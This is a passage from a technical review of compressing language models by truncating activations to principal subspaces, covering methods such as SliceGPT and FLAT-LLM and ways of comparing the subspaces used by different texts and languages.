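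Estimating Ḡ does not require the full Jacobian. If one draws a next token from the model's own distribution and computes the gradient g of its loss with respect to the activation, the expected value of ggᵀ is exactly G, the Fisher information matrix. Many methods use the real next token instead, which is simpler but only approximates G.

*Beyond Variance* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) builds a compression method on this idea. Its objective is the average of (gᵀ(x − Px))², where P is the projection onto the retained subspace, so it penalises errors along the gradient. The paper compares this method with standard PCA-style truncation and with a simpler method that first multiplies each entry of the activation by its gradient. The table shows results for Mistral-7B at half its original rank. MMLU tests knowledge in 57 subjects, and BLiMP tests whether a model can identify which of two sentences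 is grammatical.

| Method | Perplexity | MMLU | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.24 | 62.3% | 84.5% |
| Variance only | 6.12 | 51.5% | 82.3% |
| Entries weighted by gradient | 5.88 | 54.8% | 82.8% |
| Shihab and colleagues | 5.65 | 57.8% | 83.1% |

Using gradients cut the increase in perplexity by more than half. The measured damage also depended on the test. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, which tests knowledge, and 50% on BLiMP, which tests grammar. With variance-based truncation, the model lost 29% of its above-chance score on MMLU but only 6% on BLiMP. Shihab and colleagues conclude that facts tend to be stored in directions with low variance and large gradients. At 80% of the original rank, the methods gave similar results.

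Their theory is weaker than their results. The equation they solve to find P ranks directions using the covariance between activations and gradients. If the two were uncorrelated, this covariance would be zero and all directions would rank equally, even though some would still be better under the stated objective. Solving the equation therefore does not minimise that objective in general, and the direct method with Ḡ would be a useful comparison.

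*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) instead uses the model's weights to find directions that many attention heads read from or write to. For each matrix X that connects a head, the vocabulary or the position signal to the residual stream, the method computes XXᵀ, scales it so its diagonal sums to 1, and adds up the results. The leading eigenvectors of the sum are the most widely shared directions. From the first ten, Wang chose the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about tokens, because copying from earlier text depends on position.

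Wang then deleted pairs of directions from the residual stream at every layer of GPT-2 and measured the loss on ordinary text. Wang also measured copying, which is how much better the model predicts a sequence of random tokens the second time it appears.

| Two directions deleted from GPT-2 | Increase in loss | Copying ability lost |
|---|---|---|
| First two principal components | 7.0 | 87% |
| Two entries with the largest activations | 4.2 | 58% |
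| Two directions chosen from the weights | 1.6 | 92% |
| Two random directions | 0.1 | 0.2% |

The first row shows that high-variance components can be vital, so it would be a mistake to read Salfati's title too literally. This is as expected if these components carry the massive activations that attention sinks rely on. The two principal components nearly coincide with the two largest entries in five of the six models Wang tested. This deletion is harsher than truncation because it also removes the mean along each direction and is applied at every layer.

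The third row shows that directions can be crucial for one ability while contributing less to the average loss. This selectivity did not hold in Pythia-160M, where the directions chosen from the weights raised the loss by 8.1, more than twice as much as the principal components did.

Shafran and Geva chose directions by curvature to steer models. For each concept, they averaged G over example texts, kept the 128 leading eigenvectors and trained a linear classifier restricted to that subspace. This restriction lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4%, but adding the classifier's direction to the activations steered the text towards the concept more effectively, with median improvements ranging from 17% in Llama to 118% in Gemma. They had to compute a separate subspace for each concept and layer. SliceGPT, by contrast, compresses a model with a single PCA subspace at each layer for all text. Such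 a subspace has to work for contexts that depend on different directions, even if directions are weighted by average curvature.

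## Truncating every layer to compress a model

To save memory by truncating activations, the network has to store only the k coordinates at every layer, with smaller weight matrices to match. Truncating at just one place doesn't shrink the model, because each truncated vector still has d entries. Deleting entries of the residual stream directly works badly. According to *SP3* (2023), an earlier pruning method, CoFi, removed 95% of a model's weights but narrowed the stream only from 768 entries to 760. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) deleted the rows or columns of the weight matrices with the smallest norms, and perplexity rose into the thousands after just a few deletions. When they first rotated the stream onto its principal components, they could delete a fifth of its dimensions with far less damage.

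### Rotating the residual stream

Let Q be the d × d matrix whose columns are the principal components, so that Qᵀx gives the coordinates of an activation x in the principal component basis. Changing to these coordinates is a rotation, which preserves lengths. Three kinds of operation act on the residual stream, and each works equally well in the new coordinates.

A component reads from the stream through an input matrix: W_in x = (W_in Q)(Qᵀx).

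It writes its result z back through an output matrix: Qᵀ(x + W_out z) = Qᵀx + (QᵀW_out)z.

Root-mean-square (RMS) normalisation divides a vector by its length, up to a constant, and rotation doesn't change the length, so Qᵀx / ‖Qᵀx‖ = Qᵀ(x / ‖x‖).

One can therefore multiply Q into the weights in advance, including the starting vectors and the final matrix that produces the logits. The rotated network makes exactly the same predictions as the original, but its stream holds principal coordinates in order of importance. To compress the network, one deletes the last d − k columns of each W_in Q and the last d − k rows of each QᵀW_out. Some normalisation layers also subtract the average entry and multiply each entry by a learned scale. Ashkboos and colleagues move both steps into the neighbouring matrices before rotating.

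The same trick fails inside the MLP because a nonlinear function acts on each entry separately and does not commute with rotation. The MLP's hidden layer and the attention heads keep their full width.

Ashkboos and colleagues had planned to use one rotation for the whole network, but the activations at different depths were not aligned. Each attention and MLP component therefore has its own basis, so the residual stream has to change coordinates between components. This requires an extra k × k matrix on the residual path before each change of basis.

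SliceGPT's truncation differs in two ways from the kind defined earlier. It fits the components to activations after normalisation, which limits the influence of massive activations, and it doesn't centre the activations.

### What the percentage measures

In this method, "20% compression" means deleting 20% of the stream's dimensions. Each weight matrix has one side connected to the stream, so it loses 20% of its entries, but the extra matrices offset part of the saving. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with two components each, so it needs 64 extra matrices. At 20% compression, each has 3,276 rows and columns, and together they add 0.69 billion numbers to a model of 6.7 billion. The model therefore shrinks by only about 10%. At 10% compression it would grow by about 3%, and at 30% it shrinks by 22%. *FLAT-LLM* (Tian, Solgi and colleagues, 2025) also puts the overhead at 10% of memory for this model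 at 20% compression.

In *IrekoGPT*, Moriello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) tested SliceGPT on recent models. They fitted the components on 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from WikiText-2 and measured perplexity on the same dataset. The increases in loss are calculated from the perplexities.

| Dimensions deleted | Components kept | Llama-2-7B perplexity | Increase in loss | Llama-3.1-8B perplexity | Increase in loss |
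|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,096 | 5.47 | 0 | 6.24 | 0 |
| 10% | 3,686 | 5.93 | 0.08 | 8.05 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 3,276 | 6.82 | 0.22 | 11.29 | 0.59 |
| 25% | 3,072 | 7.50 | 0.32 | 13.73 | 0.79 |
| 30% | 2,867 | 8.52 | 0.44 | 19.41 | 1.13 |
| 35% | 2,662 | 10.18 | 0.62 | 27.02 | 1.47 |

Deleting the weakest tenth of the components raises the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B by 29%. In *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) deleted 10% of the dimensions from Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model. The share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 74.5% to 63.4%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 85.3% to 80.3%.

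Some of the damage comes from estimating the components poorly. Ashkboos and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8.64 for Llama-2-7B at 30% when they used 128 passages, and 8.12 when they used 1,024. Numerical precision can matter even more. Computing the eigenvectors for Llama-2-70B in single precision instead of double raised its perplexity at 30% from 5.42 to 8.75.

Ashkboos and colleagues also report that larger models tolerate slicing better. In OPT, an older family of models from Meta, the loss at 30% slicing rose by 0.46 in the smallest model and 0.05 in the largest. But size made little difference in Llama-2, where the loss rose by 0.40, 0.36 and 0.42 in the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For models of up to 13 billion parameters, they acknowledge that a smaller model trained in the usual way does better than a larger one sliced to the same size.

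### Why layers are processed in order

PCA subspaces are nested because keeping more components adds to the list without changing the earlier ones. For a fixed activation matrix, one ordered list therefore gives the optimal subspace of every size. But the matrices do not stay fixed when every layer is truncated, because truncating one layer changes the activations that reach the next.

SliceGPT therefore works from the first layer to the last. It fits the components at one layer, slices the weights, runs the sample text through the sliced layer, and fits the next components to the output. The result suits only one model size. Moriello and colleagues wanted a single model whose width a device such as a phone could adjust at run time, so they kept the whole rotated network and sliced it only when it was used. In the simplest version, they fitted every basis with the network at full width. The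 difference between this version and SliceGPT is thus the performance lost by ignoring upstream truncation.

| Dimensions deleted from Llama-3.1-8B | Separate fit for each size (SliceGPT) | One basis, fitted at full width | One basis, fitted at four widths | Four widths and corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.05 | 8.67 | 8.09 | 8.27 |
| 20% | 11.29 | 13.21 | 11.68 | 11.64 |
| 25% | 13.73 | 18.69 | 15.09 | 14.19 |
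| 30% | 19.41 | 26.84 | 20.18 | 18.91 |
| 35% | 27.02 | 57.19 | 33.92 | 29.05 |

The increase in perplexity is small at 10% compression, but at 35% perplexity doubles. Most of the increase disappears when the fit includes activations from networks running at full width and at 10, 20 and 30% compression. The last column shows results with a correction to the attention layers' value matrices, which extract the content that attention copies between tokens. Ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large changes) adjusts these matrices so that their outputs from truncated activations stay close to the originals. At 30%, the corrected model does slightly better than SliceGPT, but SliceGPT was run without this correction, so the result is not evidence that a nested basis is better than a separate one.

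The correction helps because fitting layers in sequence doesn't undo earlier errors. PCA at layer 10 finds the best approximation to the activations that arrive there, however distorted they already are. Methods that compress weight matrices have begun to approximate the original outputs instead. *Understanding Calibration and Truncation Error Propagation in Training-Free Low-Rank Compression for LLMs* (2026) chooses a compressed matrix Ŵ so that ŴX̂ is close to WX, where W is the original matrix, X is the original input and X̂ is the distorted input. *SAES-SVD* (2026) adds up two errors, one that the layer introduces and one relative to the original network, and adjusts how much the second counts for each layer.

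Errors also build up because everything an early layer writes into the residual stream passes through every later truncation. If each truncation removed a random tenth of the dimensions, a vector would keep only about 0.2% of its squared length after 60 of them. Llama-2-7B still works at 10% compression, so the subspaces kept at successive layers must overlap heavily, even though they differ enough to need separate rotations. *IntraSlice* (2026) avoids the problem by compressing only within modules and leaving the residual stream unchanged.

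Discarding the same share of variance at every layer truncates some layers more than others. Ashkboos and colleagues compared this with truncating all layers equally, at about 25% compression. It lowered the perplexity of OPT-6.7B from 12.10 to 11.94 but raised that of Llama-2-7B from 6.84 to 7.63, so the same share of variance evidently matters more at some layers than at others. Tian and colleagues instead set each layer's budget by how much the layer changes the direction of its input, and kept the most in the layers near the two ends of the network. *LACE-SVD* (2026) sets its budget by the effect on the loss and also keeps the most near the two ends.

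### Why Llama-3.1-8B tolerates less

At every size in the first table, the loss rises 2.4 to 3.2 times as much in Llama-3.1-8B as in Llama-2-7B. The loss rises even less in OPT-6.7B, which is older than both and has the same width. At 30% compression, it rises by 0.14.

Ashkboos and colleagues attribute the difference between OPT and Llama-2 to Llama-2's flatter spectrum, which has no dominant components. The amount of training may explain the flatter spectrum, since a model trained for longer may use more of its directions. Meta trained OPT on 180 billion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion. Nobody has isolated the effect of training, and the models also differ in design and vocabulary. Qwen3-1.7B fits this explanation poorly, because its developers trained it on even more text, yet its loss rose by only 0.34 at 30% compression, compared with 0.87 for Llama-3.2-1B,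 which has the same width. Qwen also predicted the test text much worse before compression (a perplexity of 16.71 against 9.75), so it may have had less predictive ability to lose.

A second reason is that variance is a worse guide to importance in the newer Llama models than in some others. Thrash and colleagues measured this by choosing the deleted directions with the output in mind. The rescaling by curvature described earlier is not a rotation and would not commute with normalisation, so they looked for a better rotation instead. For a single direction u, they minimise

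(uᵀCu)(uᵀHu),

where C is the average of xxᵀ and H is the average curvature. This is the product of average squared activation and sensitivity. The best u is the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue of τC + H/τ, for the right positive number τ. To delete several directions, they take the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of the same matrix, which minimises an upper bound on the estimated damage.

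With 10% of the dimensions deleted, this choice reduced the KL divergence between the compressed and original models' predictions from 0.75 to 0.40 in the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B. Nearly half of the damage to that model therefore came from picking the wrong directions. The choice helped much less in Mistral-7B, where the divergence fell from 0.19 to 0.17. In Llama-3.2-3B, with 30% deleted, it lowered perplexity from 57 to 30.

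These results give only an upper bound on how many directions a model needs. OPT-66B's loss rises by 0.05 when it runs on 70% of its dimensions, so 70% is nearly enough for that model on that text. Llama-3.1-8B's failure with 90% of its components does not prove that it needs more than 90%, because a better set of directions might be enough and the test truncates 64 places at once. Still, even the best method compared here for the stream, that of Thrash and colleagues, doesn't come close to making a small subspace sufficient. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' test, in which even a single middle layer needed nearly all the stream's dimensions.

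### Projecting one matrix at a time

Other methods keep the stream at full width and truncate only what enters or leaves a single weight matrix. Yu and Wu (2023), in *Compressing Transformers*, put the case for this in their subtitle, which says that features are low-rank but weights are not. ("Features" are activations.) Suppose a layer computes y = Wx + b, and let Uₖ hold the first k principal components of its outputs. Replacing y by its truncation splits the layer into two smaller ones:

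y ≈ Uₖ(UₖᵀWx + Uₖᵀb) + (I − UₖUₖᵀ) × (mean of y).

For a d × d matrix, the two new matrices have 2dk entries in total, so the method saves nothing unless k is below d/2.

Truncating outputs is better than applying the SVD to W because the SVD treats all inputs alike, whereas real inputs use some directions of W far more than others. Yu and Wu's evidence that activations are closer to low-rank than weights comes from DeiT-B, an image classifier, in which capturing 90% of the outputs' variance takes a smaller share of the dimensions than capturing 90% of the sum of the weights' squared singular values. They also removed 20% of the parameters from a 16-layer language model. Its perplexity rose from 18.66 to 22.34 with their method and to 29.76 with the SVD of the weights. This supports truncating activations instead of weights, but their method still increased the loss by 0.18, which suggests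 that the discarded directions carried some information the model used.

In *LiteASR*, Kamahori, Kasai and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Keeping 99.9% of the variance at each matrix reduced the encoder to 68% of its size and left the word error rate at 10.1%. A stronger setting reduced it to 49%, with an error rate of 11.3%. Below 99% of the variance, errors increased sharply. Kamahori and colleagues attribute the low rank to the audio, in which neighbouring frequencies rise and fall together, so their result is little evidence about text. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) derives theoretically that low-rank inputs, such as time series, lead to compressible attention, and finds that the high-rank inputs of text and vision models lead to attention matrices that do not compress.

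FLAT-LLM, by Tian and colleagues, truncates the value outputs of each attention head separately. Attention only takes weighted averages of these vectors before applying the output matrix, so the method can merge the basis into the value and output matrices without adding new ones. It compresses the MLPs by keeping only selected entries of the hidden layer. At 20% compression, the results without retraining were as follows.

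| Model | Original perplexity | FLAT-LLM | SliceGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.11 | 6.70 | 8.24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.75 | 8.15 | 16.62 |

SliceGPT's figures are higher here than in Moriello and colleagues' tests at 20%. The higher figures would be consistent with deleting about 28% of dimensions, the amount needed to remove 20% of the parameters after counting the extra matrices. The newer Llama loses 2.2 times as much as the older one with SliceGPT but only 1.3 times as much with FLAT-LLM, so much of its fragility seems to lie in the residual stream. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that attention outputs occupy fewer dimensions than the residual stream does.

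Truncation could work for each matrix separately even if the stream is not low-dimensional. If 200 matrices each read from a different set of 1,000 dimensions, the stream may still need all 4,096.

### Truncation followed by retraining

Retraining the model afterwards allows much higher compression. *ESPACE* (Sakr and Khailany, 2024) projects the input of each matrix onto a fixed subspace and then continues training all the original weights. After training, it multiplies the weights by the projection to get smaller matrices. Halving the size of a square matrix this way means keeping a quarter of its input dimensions. The perplexity of a GPT-3-style model with 22 billion parameters rose from 6.55 to 6.73 at 55% compression, after training on 330 billion tokens. Llama-2-7B's rose from 5.06 to 5.67 at 50% compression, after 200 billion tokens.

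Such a result shows that some set of weights can work with these narrow inputs. It does not show that the original weights did, because training can move information from the discarded directions into the retained ones. In Yu and Wu's experiments, even brief training hid most of the difference between two compressed models of the same size. One variant, which used the SVD of the weights with unequal ranks, raised perplexity from 18.66 to 122, but 1,000 training updates with a sample of 4,000 sentences brought it down to 20.23. Their best method had a perplexity of 22.34 before training and 19.46 after.

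Sakr and Khailany's results before retraining are therefore more informative about the original models. At 20% compression, the 22-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 6.61, within 1% of its original value. Its perplexity rose faster beyond 40% compression. In other models, the faster rise began at as little as 20%.

After retraining, the 8-billion-parameter model compressed by 21% improved on the original, with a perplexity of 7.00 instead of 7.38. Sakr and Khailany suggest that the projection filters out noise. But they also trained the model further and switched off dropout (the random zeroing of activations during training), and they report no uncompressed GPT-3 model trained in the same way. They did run that control for Llama-2-7B. The uncompressed model stayed at 5.06 and the one compressed by 21% reached 5.07, so there was no sign that the projection improved the model.

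## How to compare the principal subspaces of two kinds of text

Suppose that news articles and computer code each need 300 components at the same place in a model. The two sets of components could span the same subspace, perpendicular subspaces or anything in between, which can't be determined from the counts. A geometric comparison tests whether the leading components of the two texts point in the same directions. Cross-reconstruction measures how well one text's components compress the other's activations. A functional test measures how well the model can predict one text when its activations are restricted to the other text's directions. The results can differ widely for the same pair of texts.

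### Principal angles and subspace overlap

Let V_A and V_B be the matrices whose columns are the first k principal components of texts A and B. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on until there are k angles. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, credit the idea to Björck and Golub (1973). No search is necessary, because the singular values of the k × k matrix V_AᵀV_B are the cosines of the angles. Subspace overlap is the average of their squares:

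overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k = ‖V_AᵀV_B‖² / k,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If the subspaces differ in size, one divides by the smaller dimension. An overlap of 1 then means that the smaller subspace lies inside the larger, as Shai and colleagues point out.

Two planes in ordinary space always share at least a line, so their first angle is zero. If the planes meet at 60°, the second angle is 60° and the overlap is (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625.

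Very different sets of angles between two subspaces can give the same average overlap. An overlap of 0.5 could mean that half the dimensions coincide and the rest are perpendicular, or that every angle is 45°. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by plotting all the angles beside those for random subspaces of the same dimension.

Published scores also follow different conventions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) averages the cosines without squaring them. For two random lines in 4,096 dimensions, the average cosine is about 0.012, but the average squared cosine is only 0.00024. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) averages the angles themselves, with a random baseline of about 88.7°. An angle of 75° is only about 14° below that baseline,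 but its squared cosine is 130 times as large.

### What chance alone produces

The squared cosines between a vector and d perpendicular axes in d dimensions add up to 1, so the squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/d. For random k-dimensional subspaces, the squares of the k² entries of V_AᵀV_B therefore add up to k²/d on average, and the expected overlap is k/d.

Large subspaces must also intersect. Two k-dimensional subspaces can together span at most d dimensions, so when k exceeds d/2 they share at least 2k − d. With k = 2,600 and d = 4,096, they share at least 1,104 dimensions. For two random subspaces of this size, the squared cosines of the principal angles add up to about 2,600² / 4,096 ≈ 1,650, which divided by k gives an overlap of 0.635. The shared dimensions contribute 1,104 of that total, and the other 1,496 angles contribute about 546. In *Each Llama3-8b text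 uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, tailcalled (2024) fitted subspaces of roughly this size to single short texts.

Small subspaces overlap very little by chance in a high-dimensional space. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The activation differences gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects, including code and sport. In 5,120 dimensions, chance overlap is 4 / 5,120 ≈ 0.00078. The measured overlap averaged 0.513, or 657 times chance.

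The table compares these cases with the median size of the subspaces that *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2022) fitted to 88 languages in XLM-R.

| k | d | Dimensions shared at minimum | Chance overlap | Largest possible multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5,120 | 0 | 0.00078 | 1,280 |
| 335 | 768 | 0 | 0.436 | 2.3 |
| 2,600 | 4,096 | 1,104 | 0.635 | 1.6 |

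Multiples of chance therefore can't be compared across values of k. A fairer scale is (overlap − k/d) / (1 − k/d), which is 0 on average for random subspaces and 1 for identical ones. For k = 2,600 and d = 4,096, an overlap of 0.8 becomes 0.45 on this scale.

Statistical significance is little help with large subspaces, because even an overlap barely above chance can be highly significant. In the 2,600-dimensional case, the overlap of random pairs has a standard deviation of only about 0.0001, so an overlap of 0.64 would be some 40 standard deviations above chance, though the difference is too small to mean much.

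### Cross-reconstruction

Overlap ignores how much variance each direction carries, because it weights all directions in a subspace equally. Suppose text B varies in 100 directions and one of them holds 90% of the variance. If A's subspace contains the other 99 but not that one, the overlap is 0.99, yet A's components capture only 10% of B's variance. If instead ten directions hold 90% of the variance and A's subspace contains only those ten, the overlap is 0.1 and A's components capture 90%.

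Cross-reconstruction takes these differences into account. If C_B is the covariance matrix of text B, the ratio is

tr(V_AᵀC_BV_A) / tr(V_BᵀC_BV_B),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The numerator is the variance of B along A's k components. The denominator is the most that any k directions could capture, λ₁ + … + λₖ for text B. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, call this ratio the alignment index. They recorded neurons in two monkeys and asked whether the activity before a reach used the same ten leading components as the activity during it. It did not: each period's components captured very little of the other's variance.

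The ratio depends on which text supplies the components. A broad text's components may capture nearly all of a narrow text's variance while the narrow text's components miss most of the broad text's variance, so both ratios are worth reporting.

Both the numerator and the denominator should be computed on documents of text B that were not used to fit V_B. Otherwise B's own components score higher partly because they fit the noise in their sample. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) computes such a held-out ceiling for each language, using 25, 50 and 100 components.

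The ratio means something different if the denominator is not B's own ceiling. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) tested whether, in the text encoders of image generators, a subspace fitted to six categories of unsafe phrases also covers a seventh. It divided the share of squared length the subspace captured in the seventh category by the share it captured in the other six. If the subspace captures 90% in the six, but the best k directions for the seventh capture only 60% there, the ratio cannot exceed 0.67, however well the subspace suits the seventh. A low ratio may therefore mean only that the seventh category is more spread out.

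In d dimensions, k uniformly random directions capture k/d of B's variance on average. The ratio expected by chance is therefore k/d divided by the share of variance that B's own components explain. If k is 2,600, d is 4,096 and that share is 95%, the ratio is 0.67.

This uniform baseline is easy to beat, because activations may favour some directions whatever the text. If a model of width 4,096 used only 500 dimensions, all equally, two random ten-dimensional subspaces within those 500 would overlap by 0.02, eight times the uniform chance level of 0.0024. An overlap above the uniform baseline may therefore reflect only what all text in that model shares. Elsayed and colleagues instead drew 10,000 random subspaces according to the covariance of the full recordings, so that directions with more activity were more likely to appear. An overlap above this covariance-matched baseline shows a closer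 relation. The overlap between the monkeys' two periods fell below even this baseline, so their subspaces were closer to perpendicular than the covariance of the activity alone would predict.

### The model's loss on a borrowed subspace

Neither the geometry of two subspaces nor the variance they capture determines their effect on the model. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) found subspaces for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, and deleted them one at a time. Some pairs with high overlap hardly affected each other, and some with low overlap affected each other strongly.

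The functional comparison applies the truncation test to text B with components from text A. The model runs on B while each activation x at the chosen place becomes

x̂ = μ_B + V_AV_Aᵀ(x − μ_B).

The resulting loss can be expressed as the recovered share described earlier. *SharedSAE* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders shared between models, computes this share with the mean vector in place of zeros, so a share of 0 means that x̂ is no better than giving every token the average activation. Running the same test with B's own components gives the benchmark, and running it with k random directions gives the lower baseline. If B's own components recover 95%, A's recover 90% and random ones 20%, the model can process B almost as well with A's directions as with B's own. If B's own components recover only 30%, k is too small for B, and the comparison provides little evidence about sharing.

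### Different centres and different directions

The activations of two kinds of text can differ in their means or in the directions along which they vary around those means. Comparing uncentred data mixes up these two differences, and centring both texts on their common mean doesn't separate them.

In the following examples, activations have three entries and k = 1. Each text's activations have a variance of 4 along their main axis and 1 along each of the other two.

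| Main axes of A and B | Means of A and B | Overlap, each text centred on its own mean | Overlap, no centring | Overlap, both centred on the common mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and first | (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First and second | (0, 0, 10) and (0, 0, 10) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First and second | (0, 0, 10) and (0, 0, −10) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only centring each kind of text separately gives the right answer in all three rows. Without centring, the first component points along the mean in every row, because the squared mean of 100 is much larger than the variance of 4. This makes the texts in the top row appear perpendicular, although they vary in exactly the same way. In the bottom row, the common mean is zero, so subtracting it leaves each text with an offset of length 10 along the third axis. The offsets have opposite signs, but PCA ignores sign and finds the same first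 component for both.

The difference between the means is a result in its own right, and the functional test can isolate it. Chang and colleagues projected each language onto its own subspace, onto another language's subspace passing through that language's mean, and onto the same foreign subspace shifted to pass through the first language's mean. For text B and a foreign subspace from A, using A's mean instead of B's adds the same vector to every token's reconstruction:

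(I − V_AV_Aᵀ)(μ_A − μ_B).

This is the part of the difference between the means that lies outside A's subspace. In the top row of the table it is (0, 10, −10), with a squared length of 200, whereas truncation with the correct mean has an average squared error of 2. The covariances are identical, so all the extra damage would come from the mean. In XLM-R, too, the mean accounted for much of the damage from foreign subspaces.

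Parallel texts make it easier to separate language from subject matter. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives a model the same mathematics problems in eleven languages and builds two kinds of language subspace. The first uses only the eleven language means, whose differences span at most ten dimensions. For the second, the study subtracts from each activation the average over all translations of the same problem, scales what remains and finds its principal components. Because the problems are the same in every language, differences in subject matter largely cancel. The study compares both subspaces with ordinary principal components and with random directions, to check whether an effect comes from language or from removing any high-variance directions.

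Chang and colleagues also compared whole covariance matrices, using the distance √(Σ ln²λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of C_A⁻¹C_B. This distance needs no cutoff k, but it depends only on ratios of variances, so a direction whose variance doubles from 0.001 to 0.002 contributes as much as one whose variance doubles from 100 to 200. This makes it sensitive to the weakest directions, which are also the hardest to estimate.

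### A shared dominant component

Centring each text on its own mean doesn't remove massive activations, and the component they produce is likely to be almost the same for every text. A shared component adds 1/k to the overlap, which is large only when k is small, but it can dominate cross-reconstruction at any k. Suppose the shared component explains 97% of the variance in text B, all k of B's components explain 99%, and text A's k components explain 97.5%. The ratio of A's figure to B's is 0.985. Without the shared component, A's components explain 0.5 percentage points and B's explain 2, so the ratio is 0.25.

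Sharma and colleagues had a similar problem with a different cause. Their raw subspaces for different kinds of refusal overlapped heavily because every kind shares the decision to refuse. After they removed the two components that correlated best with that decision, some pairs still overlapped strongly, but others hardly at all.

High overlap can also arise just because the researcher made the same comparison each time. Nadaf built subspaces for writing style the same way as those for reckless speakers, and the style subspaces overlapped even more across subjects, at 0.801. Formal sentences differ from casual ones in much the same way in medicine and in code. To test whether recklessness was just another style, Nadaf measured the overlap between the shared recklessness subspace and the shared style subspace. It was 0.182, well above the chance level of 0.0016 but far too low for one subspace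 to contain the other.

### Two samples of the same text

Even samples of the same text give different components, so an overlap below 1 does not necessarily mean that two texts differ. To check, one can split each text into halves, A₁ and A₂ for the first and B₁ and B₂ for the second, which must not share documents. The overlap between A₁ and B₁ can then be compared with the overlaps between A₁ and A₂ and between B₁ and B₂. *Eigenvector overlaps of sample covariance matrices with intersecting time periods* (2025) covers samples that do share data, where the calculation must also account for their common noise.

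In *On the overlaps between eigenvectors of correlated random matrices*, Bun, Bouchaud and Potters (2016) derived a formula for how much the principal components of two independent samples should overlap if the true covariance is the same. The formula depends only on quantities that can be estimated from the samples. They applied it to the daily returns of 300 American stocks in 2004–2008 and 2008–2013. Sampling noise roughly explained the differences between the periods in the weaker components but not in the strongest, which had presumably changed.

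Sampling noise can be severe. In the earlier example of one direction with twice the variance of the rest, 8,192 tokens in 4,096 dimensions gave a first component whose squared cosine with the true direction was one third. Two such samples have independent errors, so the squared cosine between their first components is about 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, even though both come from the same kind of text. In a smooth spectrum, components near the cutoff k are especially unstable, because those just inside and just outside it have nearly equal variances and can swap places. These swaps lower the overlap but hardly affect cross-reconstruction.

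Park, Lee and Shim ran this check on two disjoint sets of 5, 10 or 20 phrases from the same category. The angles were large for the smallest sets and shrank as the sets grew. They also compared the angles between unsafe categories with those between unrelated harmless categories and between groups of dog breeds. Reference groups like these help interpret an overlap that lies between chance and the split-half value.

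Unequal samples can make one text look more distinctive than another. Suppose two texts share the same strong direction, but one sample has 8,192 tokens and the other ten million. The squared cosine between their first components is about 0.33. A third text with the same direction and ten million tokens would have a squared cosine of 0.998 with the large sample, so the small sample would wrongly make its text look different from the other two. Dividing by the geometric mean of the two within-text values, √(0.111 × 0.998) ≈ 0.333, restores the correct answer of 1. This correction is only approximate for larger subspaces, where part of every overlap is due to chance. It is safer to draw the same number of tokens from each text, spread over the same number of documents, before fitting any components.

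## Whether texts on different subjects and in different languages share subspaces

Published results range from chance-level overlap to almost complete sharing. tailcalled found that the subspaces of four short texts in Llama-3-8B overlapped about as much as random subspaces would. Chang and colleagues subtracted each language's mean activation and found that 88 languages then occupied nearly the same subspace in the middle layers of XLM-R. Both studies compared whole activations, including everything that varies from token to token. Other researchers isolate one contrast, such as the difference between a reckless and a cautious speaker, and test whether its directions stay the same when the subject changes. Those few directions could be the same for medicine and code even if most of the variation in the activations differed.

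### One subspace for each short text

In a post on the forum LessWrong in May 2024, tailcalled tried to find the dimensions that Llama-3-8B uses for a particular text. The procedure had four steps:

1. Run the model on a short text, record the vectors that all 32 layers add to the residual stream at every token, and stack them in one matrix.
2. Compute the SVD of this matrix, without centring.
3. Run the model on the same text again, projecting everything the layers add onto the first n directions. The same n directions serve all the layers.
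4. Search for the n at which the text becomes as probable as it was in the unmodified model.

A text beginning "I believe the meaning of life is" needed 1,886 directions, or 46% of the model's width, to remain probable under the truncated model. When tailcalled generated text with this truncated model, it continued the prompt with ungrammatical sentences about being happy. It wrote much the same with no prompt, whereas the full model usually starts a mathematics exercise.

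The broken grammar suggested that the projection had removed general skills that the model did not need for this text. To find the directions that the model needs for most texts, tailcalled compared four texts, which were the one about life, an explanation of relativity, an email congratulating colleagues and a list of French translations. Their subspaces averaged about 64% of the 4,096 dimensions. For each pair, the sum of the squared cosines was within about 1% of the value expected by chance, k_A × k_B / 4,096.

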